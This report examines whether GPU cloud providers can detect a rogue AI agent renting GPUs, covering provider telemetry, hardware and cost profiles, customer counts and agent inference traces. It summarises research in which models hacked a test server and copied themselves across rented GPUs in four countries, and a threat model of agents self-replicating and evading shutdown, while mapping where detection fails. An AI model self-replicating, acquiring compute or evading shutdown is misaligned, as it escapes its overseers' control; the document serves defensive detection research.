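# Can a GPU cloud provider tell a rogue AI agent's inference from an ordinary customer's?

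## The detection problem and what a provider can see

A GPU cloud rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most current AI models, by the hour or the second. Providers range from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud to marketplaces where private owners rent out single machines. Some customers use the chips for training, which produces a new model or improves an existing one. Many others use them only for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, these customers can run it without sending anything to the company that made it.

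*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, defines the common kind of AI agent as a large language model inside a program that lets it plan a step, act through its tools, observe the outcome and start again. Businesses already use agents like this to answer customers and write code. A rogue agent runs and acquires resources without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for it. The report describes one way this could happen, in which an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown, and the copies keep running after the task somebody first gave it has ended.

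This definition excludes much of what a provider's fraud team worries about. A criminal who rents a GPU and uses an agent to write phishing emails has authorised that agent, so the agent is not rogue, however much harm it does.

A rogue agent could use a GPU cloud much as any other customer does: open an account, rent one to eight GPUs, download an open-weight model and run its own inference there. The detection problem is whether the provider can tell this account from a legitimate one running the same software, using only what it observes.

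Detection is difficult mostly because an ordinary customer can run the same software as a rogue agent. A useful test would check whether a provider can tell the agent from a start-up or hobbyist who runs the same model, in the same agent program, on the same type of GPU. Telling it from a film studio that renders frames is much easier, and success at that would prove little. There appears to be no published test of the harder comparison, so the evidence comes from related work, such as experiments that sort computing jobs into types, and from expert opinion.

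Expert opinion is mostly discouraging. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, and concluded that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. One interviewee, a software engineer, thought it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people. A GPU cloud probably has a harder task, because it has to distinguish one agent from another. These findings are judgements rather than measurements, and only four of the interviews informed the chapter on infrastructure.

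### What, who and to whom

Discussions of this problem often run three questions together.

- What is the machine computing? Workload classification is the attempt to answer this from outside, by assigning a job to a category such as training or inference from signals that the provider can observe.
- Who is the customer? Providers approach this with know-your-customer checks (KYC), which verify a customer's identity before or during service.
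- What does the workload do to other people? Here the evidence is mostly complaints from those on the receiving end.

Suppose that two accounts each rent one GPU of the same type, and that a perfect classifier examines both. It correctly identifies both workloads as inference with the same open-weight model, inside an agent program that reads and sends e-mail. The first account belongs to a two-person company that uses the program to answer its customers. No person or company is responsible for the second, which an AI agent opened, pays for with money it earned online, and uses to send its own e-mail. The classifier's output does not identify who is responsible for either account or distinguish helpful replies from attempts to steal passwords.

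The second and third questions also need separate answers. A fully verified customer may be stealing passwords, while an agent that nobody runs may be doing honest translation work for pay. A team that waits for complaints will find harmful customers of every kind but miss a rogue agent that gives nobody cause to complain.

A provider can correctly identify a customer and still be misled. Reid and colleagues raise the case of agent instances that keep running after an organisation believes it has decommissioned them. If such an instance runs on a rented GPU, the account may well carry a real company's name and a valid card, and it would pass an identity check. But nobody at the company knows that the agent is still running, and the provider can only learn that by asking. The provider also cannot rely on a credential that belongs to the agent itself. Commercial agent platforms can issue identifiers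 to their own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer.

Another practitioner interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues recommended giving up on technical traces and checking whether what agents produce is bad. This is sensible advice for a company that operates an agent and can read its output, but a GPU cloud normally cannot read that output.

### Five layers of provider data

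*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data a provider has and sorts it into five layers. It draws on the privacy policies of six providers, large and small, and on interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. In the paper, a node is a single server, which may hold several GPUs, and a cluster is a group of linked nodes. The ratings below come from the paper and date from 2024.

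| Layer | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer alter it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses, device identifiers | Yes | Yes, potentially much of it |
| Billing records | Type of hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, for monitoring and maintenance | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
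| Node measurements | How heavily the job uses a GPU's cores and memory bandwidth | Some providers did, with existing tools | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code or data | The program, its inputs, its settings | No; providers cannot normally inspect it, by design | Not rated |

Heim and colleagues wanted to help regulators find the training of the largest models, on tens of thousands of chips. They proposed starting with a size filter that excludes "the vast majority of workloads", and suggested that safety rules could exempt smaller customers. This scheme deliberately excludes an agent on a handful of GPUs, so their ratings need some adjustment before a fraud team can use them.

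Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but at this scale they do little to distinguish an agent from an ordinary customer. A company's chatbot and an agent could both produce a record of one GPU rented around the clock for a month. For customer information, Heim and colleagues thought that providers could borrow the most thorough identity checks from banking, up to commissioning intelligence reports on a customer, because few customers can afford to train a frontier model. That reasoning fails for accounts that spend as little as a hobbyist does, because there are too many of them to check so thoroughly.

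If the whole workload fits on one server, the provider also has less to measure at the cluster layer. There is no traffic between servers, which leaves mainly power draw.

The fifth layer would show what a customer is computing, but the provider cannot see into it. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot verify which model a customer has deployed without seeing the customer's code or data. In practice, a provider often cannot even establish that two accounts run the same software. Heim and colleagues had some hope for confidential computing, hardware that could let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job while keeping the rest secret. Such a proof would have limited value here, because a rogue agent could truthfully prove that it runs a popular open-weight model.

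Flow records are also useful, but the table's examples don't include them. A flow record logs the addresses, times and volume of a network connection without its content. The network data that Heim and colleagues list concern traffic inside the cluster, whereas an agent that works online has to exchange traffic with the outside world.

The 2024 table was least certain about the node layer, and current documentation makes that doubt more specific. Measurements at this layer are a form of telemetry, meaning hardware readings, such as power draw and memory use, that do not show the customer's code or data. On the large clouds, the customer often has to switch them on. According to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*, readings of GPU activity, memory, temperature and power come from a monitoring program on the rented server, which also needs an NVIDIA driver. AWS's *metrics collected by CloudWatch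 agent* describes this program's readings as additions to the measurements that are on by default. Similarly, Google Cloud's *monitor gpus* recommends Google's Ops Agent for tracking GPU activity and memory on ordinary virtual machines. Crusoe, a smaller GPU cloud, publishes readings every 60 seconds, but only from machines with its telemetry program installed, according to its *Virtual Machines Metrics*.

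Google also measures some GPUs from outside the customer's machine. *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, a post by two Google engineers, says the company collects these "out-of-band" metrics at the infrastructure layer. They include each GPU's power consumption, activity and temperature, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor VMs and clusters*. Collecting them should not depend on what the customer installs. But Google offers them on only five of its GPU machine families, from the A3 Mega to the A4X Max, and only for machines that belong to a reservation. Spot machines, which Google rents out cheaply and can take back at short notice, do not get them.

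Big customers get the most detailed monitoring. Prime Intellect, which also rents out GPUs, gives customers with reserved clusters a ready-made dashboard of GPU, server and network readings. Someone who rents a single machine on demand may produce no GPU readings unless they install the monitoring software. Missing readings are therefore weak grounds for suspicion, because many legitimate customers will never install it.

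Such documentation describes only what providers offer their customers, and their internal monitoring may go further. In the interviews behind the 2024 table, providers said they often already collected cluster and node measurements to understand workloads and optimise their services. Google's out-of-band metrics show that outside measurement is possible on some hardware. Public sources do not establish whether the typical provider takes such measurements of a single rented GPU and keeps them long enough for a fraud team to use.

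### How the view changes with the service

How much of this a provider can see also depends on what it rents out. With a hosted model endpoint, the customer sends text to a model that the provider runs and gets text back, without renting a machine. The provider knows which model is running because it installed it, and every step of an agent's reasoning arrives as a request that the provider can log. Bollinger and colleagues note that some model providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs, so a contract may prevent logging that is technically possible. Heim and colleagues exclude services of this kind from their scope.

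Bollinger and colleagues rank monitoring traffic to inference providers' addresses as the best detection method, and one of their interviewees called it the most reliable strategy available today. It works because an agent that depends on a leading commercial model has to send its reasoning to that model's servers. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented GPU sends no such traffic. Bollinger and colleagues also consider agents on hardware that the operator controls, where there is no billing relationship and no third party can see the activity. A rented GPU falls between a commercial model and operator-controlled hardware, because the GPU provider cannot read the agent's reasoning but owns the machine and bills for its use.

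A container marketplace gives the provider's side more technical access than its customers may realise. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and it shares the operating system of the machine that hosts it. Whoever controls that operating system can usually read the GPU's counters and list the running processes, without any monitoring program on the customer's side. On a marketplace, that person is often a private owner, while the marketplace company holds the account and payment details, so neither has all the information. These points follow from how containers work, but how many owners look at the counters or processes is unknown.

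A provider may have access to customer information without having permission to use it for screening. RunPod is a GPU cloud for businesses building AI applications, and its *Privacy Policy* does not apply to information it processes on behalf of its business customers. RunPod's agreements with those customers may apply instead, so its fraud team would have to read the contract before using the information in screening.

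The standard product of the large clouds is a virtual machine, which gives the customer a complete operating system on part of a physical server. The driver that reads the GPU's counters normally runs inside that system, which is why AWS, Google and Crusoe all ask customers to install software. From outside the virtual machine, the provider can still see billing records and network traffic volumes, and on some hardware it has measurements like Google's.

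When a customer rents a whole server, the provider software that divides a machine among customers can disappear. The provider must then rely on the server's power draw, its network port, and the management hardware on its circuit board. Detection may suffer less than this suggests. abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar say their account of Google's monitoring also applies to whole servers with supported GPU types, so the GPU type and rental terms can matter more than whether the customer rents a virtual machine or the entire computer.

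### Measuring whether a test works

Whatever data a provider uses, its test will miss some rogue agents and flag some legitimate customers. The true-positive rate is the share of rogue agents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate customers that it flags.

To judge how likely a flagged account is to be a rogue agent, an analyst needs the test's precision, which neither figure gives. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue agents. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all screened accounts that are rogue agents. If rogue agents are rare, most flagged accounts can belong to legitimate customers even when the test rarely flags a legitimate customer.

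Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high for classifying very large workloads, because of the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Searching through small accounts is much harder, and far more innocent customers could be wrongly flagged.

The rates also differ in how easy they are to measure. A provider can estimate its false-positive rate by running a test on its existing customers, if it assumes that nearly all of them are legitimate. Measuring the true-positive rate requires a sample of known rogue agents. Researchers could stage some, though staged agents might behave differently from real ones. The base rate is unknown.

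A shortage of known cases also limits which detection methods a provider can use. An AI security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues about years of attempts to flag abnormal server or browser behaviour automatically: "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures that analysts wrote by hand worked better, but these were based on threats they had already seen. Analysts have few if any confirmed examples of rogue agents on rented GPUs to base signatures on.

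## What hardware one agent would rent

A provider can work out what a rogue agent would need to rent even without confirmed cases to study. The agent's model has to fit in GPU memory, which limits the type and number of GPUs. The amount of text the agent produces determines how busy the GPUs are, and the bill depends on the rental price and the hours used.

### How much memory a model needs

The rule of thumb is:

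memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory for the parameters alone (27 billion × 2 bytes). NVIDIA's A100 and H100, two common data-centre GPUs, are available with 80 GB, so either could hold this model with 26 GB to spare.

Software overhead takes up some of the spare memory, and most of the rest holds the key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the text.

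In a test FriendliAI published with a compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, about 34 GB of cache had room for 1,016,288 tokens at 8 bits per value. That is about 33 kilobytes per token, or 67 at 16 bits. At 16 bits, an agent with 25,000 tokens of instructions, code and past steps in its context would need less than 2 GB of cache. At the model's standard limit of 262,144 tokens, it would need about 17.5 GB, which together with the model's weights would nearly fill an 80 GB card.

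This probably explains why vLLM's official hardware list includes more memory than the formula requires. vLLM is a free program that many customers use to run open-weight models, and its developers publish a setup guide for each popular one. For the 16-bit version, the guide *Qwen3.6 27B* lists two H100s or one H200, a newer card with 141 GB. An agent that keeps its text short can run the model on one 80 GB card.

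A customer can also compress the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, usually with some loss of accuracy. The 27 billion parameters take 27 GB at 8 bits each and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. vLLM lists a single 40 GB GPU for the 8-bit version and a single 24 GB GPU, which has as much memory as a high-end gaming card, for a 4-bit version. The calculated sizes are minimums, because publishers often leave some parts of a compressed model at higher precision. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of this model takes about 22 GB.

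So the same agent with the same model could run on a gaming card, one data-centre GPU or two. A provider that searched only for A100s and H100s would miss some of these setups.

### The hardware in Palisade's experiments

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, provides the most direct evidence of what a self-copying agent can run on. The researchers made a second server deliberately easy to break into and instructed agents to copy their own model and software to it. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

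Qwen3.6-27B ran on one 80 GB A100 and succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs (33 percent) in which it did not refuse the task. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B ran on two 80 GB H100s and succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs (19 percent). The larger model's success rate would be much lower if refusals counted as failures, because it refused in 77 of its 124 runs.

The smaller model did at least as well on hardware that cost about a quarter as much. Each model had fewer than 50 runs, so the gap could be due to chance, and the two models also worked inside different agent programs. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a capable agent needs a lot of GPUs. These success rates will become outdated sooner than the hardware. As a guide to what later open-weight models might manage, Air and colleagues gave the same task to the commercial model Claude Opus 4.6. It set up a working copy of the 122-billion-parameter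 model in 29 of 36 runs.

Two H100s have 160 GB between them, too little for the larger model at 16 bits. The formula gives 244 GB. In *Qwen3.5-122B-A10B NVFP4 Quantized for DGX Spark*, alpertor reports files of about 234 GB at 16 bits and 75.6 GB at 4 bits. Air and colleagues report copying about 119 GB of weights (the files that hold the parameters), close to half the 16-bit size, so they almost certainly used an 8-bit version.

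At 8 bits, vLLM's *Qwen3.5 122B A10B* lists four H100s or two H200s. Palisade used only two H100s, which left about 41 GB for everything except the parameters. Spheron, a GPU cloud, estimates that the model needs 136 GB in total at this precision, which also fits on two H100s. At 4 bits, the whole model fits on one 80 GB card, according to vLLM.

The researchers also tested their smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, outside the laboratory setup. They rented four machines from three GPU clouds, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three machines had one A100 each, and the fourth had one H100. After one prompt on the first machine, the model copied itself to the other three in turn, without further human help, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. At the prices in the paper, renting all four machines for that long would cost less than $30.

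Each cloud provider had only one or two of these single-GPU rentals to examine. The demonstration does not show that an agent can rent a GPU for itself, because the researchers opened and paid for the accounts. An agent that spread this way would run on machines that other customers had rented, so the provider's records would describe those customers.

### The largest open-weight models

Larger models can fill a whole server. Most of them use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token. The "A10B" in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B means that about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model faster, but all 122 billion parameters still have to be in memory.

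DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. Its developers publish it mostly at 4 bits, in files totaling about 865 GB. Spheron calculates that it fits on a server with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB of memory in total, but not on one with eight H100s.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Hyperstack, another GPU cloud, measured its 4-bit files at 1,561 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists eight NVIDIA B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs as the easiest setup. vLLM's *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a guide to a model of similar size, lists the B300's memory as 268 GB. The guide also shows how much compression reduces the number of GPUs needed. Qwen3.8 needs 24 B300s at 16 bits, 16 at 8 bits and eight at 4 bits.

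Eight GPUs is therefore a convenient upper limit for a single agent, but some customers use more than that to run one copy of a model. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 H100s across four servers for $64 an hour, slightly less than RunPod's price of about $72 for eight B300s. A fraud team that excluded accounts with more than eight GPUs from its search would miss that setup.

### How busy one agent would keep a GPU

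Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a highly active agent could generate more than 5 million output tokens a day. The figure is illustrative rather than measured from a real agent, but it is a useful high-activity case. Five million tokens a day averages about 58 tokens a second.

vLLM tested Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits on one MI300X, an AMD data-centre GPU with 192 GB, in October 2026. The test included real requests from coding agents, with 10,000 to 25,000 tokens of text in view. When the GPU handled one request at a time, its speed depended heavily on the settings:

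| Setup | Tokens a second | Time needed for 5 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default settings | 27 | 51 hours |
| Faster attention software | 68 | 20 hours |
| The same, with speculative decoding | 161 | 9 hours |

In speculative decoding, a small add-on drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. The times in the last column come from simple division and leave out the time the GPU spends processing the agent's input, which can be considerable for an agent that reads long files.

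With good settings, one current GPU can support one very active agent, or perhaps two or three that take turns. With default settings, it can support one at this rate only if it processes several requests together. Memory speed largely determines how fast a GPU can answer a single request, and an A100 reads its memory less than half as fast as an MI300X. So on an A100, the 16-bit model would probably fall short of 58 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

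The 122-billion-parameter model is faster because fewer of its parameters are active. The provider immers.cloud, which sells ready-made servers for it, lists about 100 tokens a second on two A100s and 107 on two H100s. One agent averaging 58 tokens a second would keep either pair busy for a little over half the day.

A GPU produces far more text in total when it handles many requests at once, although each request runs more slowly. The vLLM project tested Qwen3.8 on eight NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, using requests with about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. A single request ran at 101 tokens a second. With 32 requests at once, each ran at about 42 tokens a second, and with 128, at about 18.

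Total output in that test works out to roughly 1,200 tokens a second for 32 requests and 1,900 for 128. That is enough for about 20 or 33 very active agents at 58 tokens a second each. No single request ran that fast under that load, so each agent would have to run more than one at a time, for example by splitting its work among sub-agents.

Long texts would reduce these numbers. The server had memory for 506 requests at once when vLLM limited each one to 9,240 tokens, but only 25 when the limit was the full 262,144.

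A single agent renting such a server for itself would use perhaps 3 to 5 percent of what the machine can produce but pay for all of it. Sharing the server with other agents or running a smaller model would make more economic sense.

### The monthly invoice

A month of continuous rental is about 730 hours. RunPod charges for dedicated GPUs by the second, even when they are idle, as is normal for rented machines. The bill therefore depends on how long the agent keeps the GPU, regardless of how much text it generates.

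In June 2026, the comparison site GPU Cost listed one 80 GB A100 at $1.39 an hour on RunPod and $0.74 on Vast.ai, a marketplace of privately owned machines. Air and colleagues give a range of $1 to $2 an hour.

H100 prices vary much more, from $1.35 to $10 an hour across the ten providers in Keenable's *Marketplace H100s reach $1.35–$2.04 per hour; dependable capacity costs much more*. It lists AWS at $6.97, including a gigabyte of outgoing traffic per hour. Peterson, in *Vast.ai GPU Pricing 2026*, found H100s on Vast.ai at about $2.40 an hour in November 2026, though he writes for Thunder Compute, a competitor that charges $3.20.

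At the top end, Spheron charged $38.40 an hour for eight H200s on 3 November 2026. The invoices below are for 730 hours, about a month, at these prices and exclude storage, traffic and tax.

| Model | GPUs | Size of the model files | Price per hour | Monthly invoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, 16 bits | One A100 | 54 GB | $0.74 to $1.39 | $540 to $1,010 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, 8 bits | Two H100s | 119 GB | $4.80 to $13.94 | $3,500 to $10,200 |
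| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly 4 bits | Eight H200s | 865 GB | $38.40 | $28,000 |
| Kimi K3, 4 bits | Eight B300s | 1,561 GB | About $72 | About $52,600 |

For two GPUs, AWS is the most expensive provider and Vast.ai the cheapest. AWS charges almost three times as much for the same hardware, so a spending threshold that suits one provider will not suit another. GPU-hours are easier to compare across providers.

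An agent could spend less than the table suggests. GPU Cost lists the L4, a 24 GB card, at $0.33 an hour on Vast.ai, or about $240 a month. The card could hold a 4-bit version of the 27-billion-parameter model, but it would probably run far too slowly for 5 million tokens a day. An agent with less work to do could still use it.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that the same 5 million tokens would cost about $75 a day from a commercial model, which comes to nearly $2,300 a month. One rented A100 is cheaper if it can keep up, while eight B300s cost more than 20 times as much. An agent that had to earn its own rent would have a strong reason to choose the smallest model that could do its work. This is inferred from prices, and nobody has observed what such an agent would choose.

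### The profile a provider would see

This profile describes an agent-scale workload, meaning inference for one agent or a handful of agents on one to eight GPUs:

- **GPU type:** most likely an A100 or H100, with gaming cards possible for compressed models and H200s or B300s for the largest ones. In *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?*, Vast.ai recommends the L40S, H100 and H200 to anyone who wants to run a language model, so a rogue agent that followed the provider's own advice would choose the same cards as ordinary customers.
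- **GPU count:** probably one or two. Eight is plausible for a group of agents or for one with plenty of money.
- **Hours:** up to 730 a month for each GPU if the agent works continuously, but possibly only a few. Palisade's whole chain took less than three hours.
- **Storage:** somewhat more than the model files. Lambda, a GPU cloud, asks for about 1.9 TB of free space for Kimi K3, roughly a fifth more than its files take up. The same margin would give about 65 GB for the 27-billion-parameter model and 145 GB for the 8-bit 122-billion-parameter one.
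- **Cost:** roughly $500 to $5,000 a month for one or two GPUs outside the largest clouds, and $28,000 or more for eight of the newer ones.

The rental hours are the least certain part of the profile. An agent could stop its machine between tasks to save money, but it would have to reload the model each time, and RunPod allows 60 minutes for the first setup of Kimi K3. Storage can outlast the GPU rental. Peterson notes that Vast.ai keeps charging for a stopped machine's disk. An agent that kept one model's files on disk and rented GPUs intermittently would still fit the profile, but so would a great many ordinary customers.

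## The legitimate customers who rent the same hardware

A rogue agent on one or two A100s would share its provider with thousands of customers who rent the same cards for ordinary work, so a fraud team would have to look through many innocent accounts to find it. Many of these customers also run agents, and some of those agents now rent GPUs for their owners.

### What GPU clouds publish about their customers

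RunPod publishes more about its customers than most providers do, but its numbers conflict. In January 2026, RunPod (2026) announced that it served more than a million developers, from individuals to corporate teams that spend millions of dollars a year. Seven weeks later, *The AI market looks nothing like the narrative* (Daniels, 2026), a post on the company's blog, put the figure at more than 500,000 developers and companies. Sacra's *RunPod*, an analyst profile, also gives the lower figure for January 2026, up from 100,000 in May 2024. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Runpod raises $100M to build the leading cloud platform for AI developers* (2026) again reported more than a million. The two figures may measure different things, such as registered people and paying accounts, but RunPod defines neither in its statements.

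Both probably include people who signed up and left. SiliconANGLE reports that 80 percent of developers who deploy something come back to build more, but not how many deploy anything.

RunPod could be more precise about which models its customers use. Daniels describes internal systems that classify them, partly by having a language model analyse production logs. Heim and colleagues thought a provider could not normally learn this much without seeing code or data, but the logs presumably contain some of both. RunPod has published only rankings and percentages. According to a March press release from RunPod (2026), its customers self-host Alibaba's Qwen more often than any other language model, and vLLM runs 40 percent of the platform's language-model endpoints.

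Those rankings make a fraud team's job harder. Palisade's self-copying agents ran on Qwen models, so an agent that did the same would be using the platform's most common model family, quite possibly with the most common serving program.

Vast.ai gives no customer count, but its undated homepage, *Rent GPUs*, advertises more than 20,000 GPUs and more than 700,000 transactions a month. If every customer rented one whole GPU, about 20,000 could be renting at any moment. A transaction could just as well be a payment as a new rental. If every transaction were a new rental, the average GPU would be rented about 35 times a month, and most rentals would be short.

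### How many accounts would match the profile

None of these figures gives the number of accounts that run inference for an agent-scale workload, so the table below estimates it for RunPod alone. Only the first row comes from the company, and the percentages are guesses with deliberately wide ranges.

| Assumption | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registered developers | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who rent in a given month | 5% | 30% |
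| Share of those who run a language model on one to eight GPUs | 10% | 40% |
| Matching accounts | 2,500 | 120,000 |

The low case assumes that most developers have stopped renting and that the rest mainly train models or make images and video. This is plausible for RunPod. One customer, the image-model site Civitai, told the company that it trains over 800,000 small model add-ons a month on more than 500 GPUs at once. The high case assumes that nearly a third of developers rent every month and that language models are their most common use. Both cases count one account per developer, although teams often share an account.

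A rough check against revenue doesn't narrow the range, because the low and high cases both give believable results. Sacra estimates that RunPod was earning $325 million a year in September 2026, or about $27 million a month. In the low case, 2,500 customers who each kept an A100 all month at $1.39 an hour would pay about $2.5 million, or 9 percent of monthly revenue. In the high case, if the 120,000 accounts brought in half of the revenue, they would spend an average of about $113 a month each, enough for 81 hours on an A100.

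RunPod's revenue limits how many customers can rent around the clock. If RunPod earned all its revenue from single A100s at that price, about 26,700 of them could run continuously. Cheaper cards would raise that limit, and RunPod's large corporate customers lower it. Most accounts in the high case must therefore rent for only part of the month.

If a calculation needs one number, the geometric mean of the low and high estimates is about 17,000 accounts, a factor of seven from each. RunPod's staff could make a much better estimate because billing records show how many GPUs each account rented and for how long, but they would still have to separate inference from other work.

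### How agents use a model differently from chatbots

A provider could rule out some of these customers if agents used GPUs in a recognisable way. The evidence comes from inference traces, which are logs of the requests that a model server receives, usually with the text removed. Most of the well-known traces are of little help. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) points out that public traces such as BurstGPT and Splitwise, which used traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, mainly record people chatting or asking for single completions.

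Zhu and colleagues released their own trace, which covers about eight months of real work by 43 developers using two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) compares it with 14 other workloads, some of which appear here. Each call is one request to the model, and the input is all the text the model has to take into account.

| Workload | Calls per session | Average input per call, in tokens |
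| --- | --- | --- |
| Business customers' API requests | 1.0 | 900 |
| Chat, BurstGPT | 4.2 | 1,000 |
| Chat, consumer service | 1.9 | 2,300 |
| Coding agent, commercial service | 1.6 | 5,700 |
| Agents in airline, retail and telecom benchmarks | 11 to 16 | 11,000 to 15,000 |
| Coding agent in the SWE-bench benchmark | 47 | 22,000 |
| Coding agents, TraceLab | 83 | 154,000 |

The inputs are long because each time the model uses a tool, such as a search or a command, the agent program adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In the median step that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the input contained about 119,000 tokens of earlier text and 875 new tokens, and the model wrote 214.

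A server that still has the earlier text in its key-value cache only needs to process the new text. In TraceLab, 95.7 percent of all input tokens came from the cache. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) also found that each turn reuses most of the history and adds relatively little. An agent on a single GPU could benefit even more, because it would not share the cache with other users.

These differences may not hold for every agent. The commercial coding agent in the fourth row averaged fewer than two calls per session, about as many as the consumer chatbot, and its inputs were only two to three times as long. The trace covers just two hours, which may have cut long sessions short, but a rule based on TraceLab would still miss an agent that worked like this one.

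Agents also pause while their tools run. Only 4 percent of the tool calls in TraceLab lasted more than a minute, but these accounted for 85 percent of all the time spent on tools. The share of an agent's time spent on tools varies widely with the task. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on six categories of task. The model accounted for up to 90 percent of the time in some categories, while tools took up to 84 percent in others. The same agent program could therefore keep a GPU busy during one task and leave it mostly idle during another.

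Longer pauses usually occur because the agent is waiting for a person. Chang and colleagues also examined 35,037 sessions with a coding agent in commercial use over a single day. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20 percent of the time. The rest was spent waiting, for example for someone to approve an action or give the next instruction. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some continued overnight.

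These studies contain little else about activity at night. Nighttime activity would be a weak signal anyway for a provider with customers around the world. RunPod reports use in 183 countries and names India as its second-largest market, so a GPU busy at 3 a.m. New York time may be serving an office in Bangalore.

### Whether the difference exposes a rogue agent

These traits come from the agent program, so a rogue agent and an authorised one that run the same program would share them. Long inputs, heavy reuse and tool pauses could help a provider rule out some chatbots and simple endpoints, but every customer who runs an agent on a rented GPU would remain. Vast.ai's page *AI Agents* advertises that use, with open models that it says cost over 90 percent less per token than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. The provider also can't normally read the model server's logs, so it would have to infer the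 traits from hardware or network measurements.

The absence of a human user is a more promising clue, since a rogue agent has no owner who reads its output and approves its actions. Zhu and colleagues found that most failures to reuse earlier text came just after an agent finished a request, when its user took so long to reply that the server cleared the cache. If a GPU's workload never showed these long waits, the agent running on it might have no human user.

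Several ordinary customers also run inference without a live user. The table compares common uses with the profile of a rogue agent. The GPU counts and hours are estimates, and the prompt lengths come from the most similar trace, where one exists.

| Use | GPUs | Hours a month | Typical prompt, in tokens | What interrupts the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private chatbot | 1 | 20 to 730 | 1,000 to 2,300 | The user stops typing |
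| Start-up's always-on endpoint | 1 to 8 | 730 | About 900, more if it serves agents | Quiet periods among its customers |
| Overnight batch processing | 1 to 8 | About 240 | As long as the documents | Very little until the queue is empty |
| Coding agent on a self-hosted model | 1 or 2 | 170 to 730 | 5,700 to 154,000 | Tools, and the developer's reading and typing |
| Researcher's evaluation run | 1 to 8 | A few to 100 | 11,000 to 22,000 | Tools |
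| Rogue agent | 1 to 8 | A few to 730 | Like any other agent's | Tools, and replies from people or websites |

Among legitimate workloads, evaluation runs most closely resemble an unattended agent. A researcher testing how well a model handles software tasks gives it hundreds of them and leaves it to run. Chang and colleagues note that an agent in a benchmark moves on as soon as the last operation finishes, because it has nobody to wait for. The resemblance was even closer when Palisade, doing authorised research as a legitimate customer of three GPU clouds, rented GPUs in four countries and let a model copy itself between them. Any test based on behaviour alone would have to flag that research.

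A rogue agent's GPU use might also have pauses that look human. An agent that earned money by answering email or translating would wait for its clients, and its GPU would be idle while they slept.

Coding agents with an attentive user can also be quite autonomous. The median session in TraceLab had 15 steps that followed a tool result rather than a user message, but 1% of sessions had more than 1,100. A limit on these steps that spared ordinary sessions would still catch the heaviest legitimate users.

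Token volume separates some of these customers better. The 43 developers' agents wrote 186.9 million tokens, or about 4.3 million per developer over the eight months. The highly active agent that Bollinger and colleagues imagined would write more than 5 million a day. A GPU that produces that much every day for weeks is probably not serving a single developer, but it could easily be serving a start-up's customers or working through a batch of documents.

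Five million tokens a day is probably too high for a single agent of this kind. The average step in TraceLab produced 523 tokens, so the agent would need to start a new step about every nine seconds, day and night, including time for tool calls. A group of agents working in parallel could manage that. One agent would probably write much less, which would make it look more like a developer's assistant.

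All of this reasoning is based on traces from authorised agents, collected from shared services, benchmark runs and developers' own logs. None of the traces covers a rogue agent or a GPU rented by a single customer.

### Agents that rent machines with permission

Vast.ai now seeks business from AI agents that open its website, choose a GPU and start it, behavior that would once have looked alarming. Its homepage offers infrastructure on which AI agents "autonomously design, procure, and optimize their own compute". A new customer can start with $5. According to the company's guide *Using Vast.ai with Agents*, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can find machines, rent them, shut them down and manage billing. An agent can also connect to the machine it has rented and operate it.

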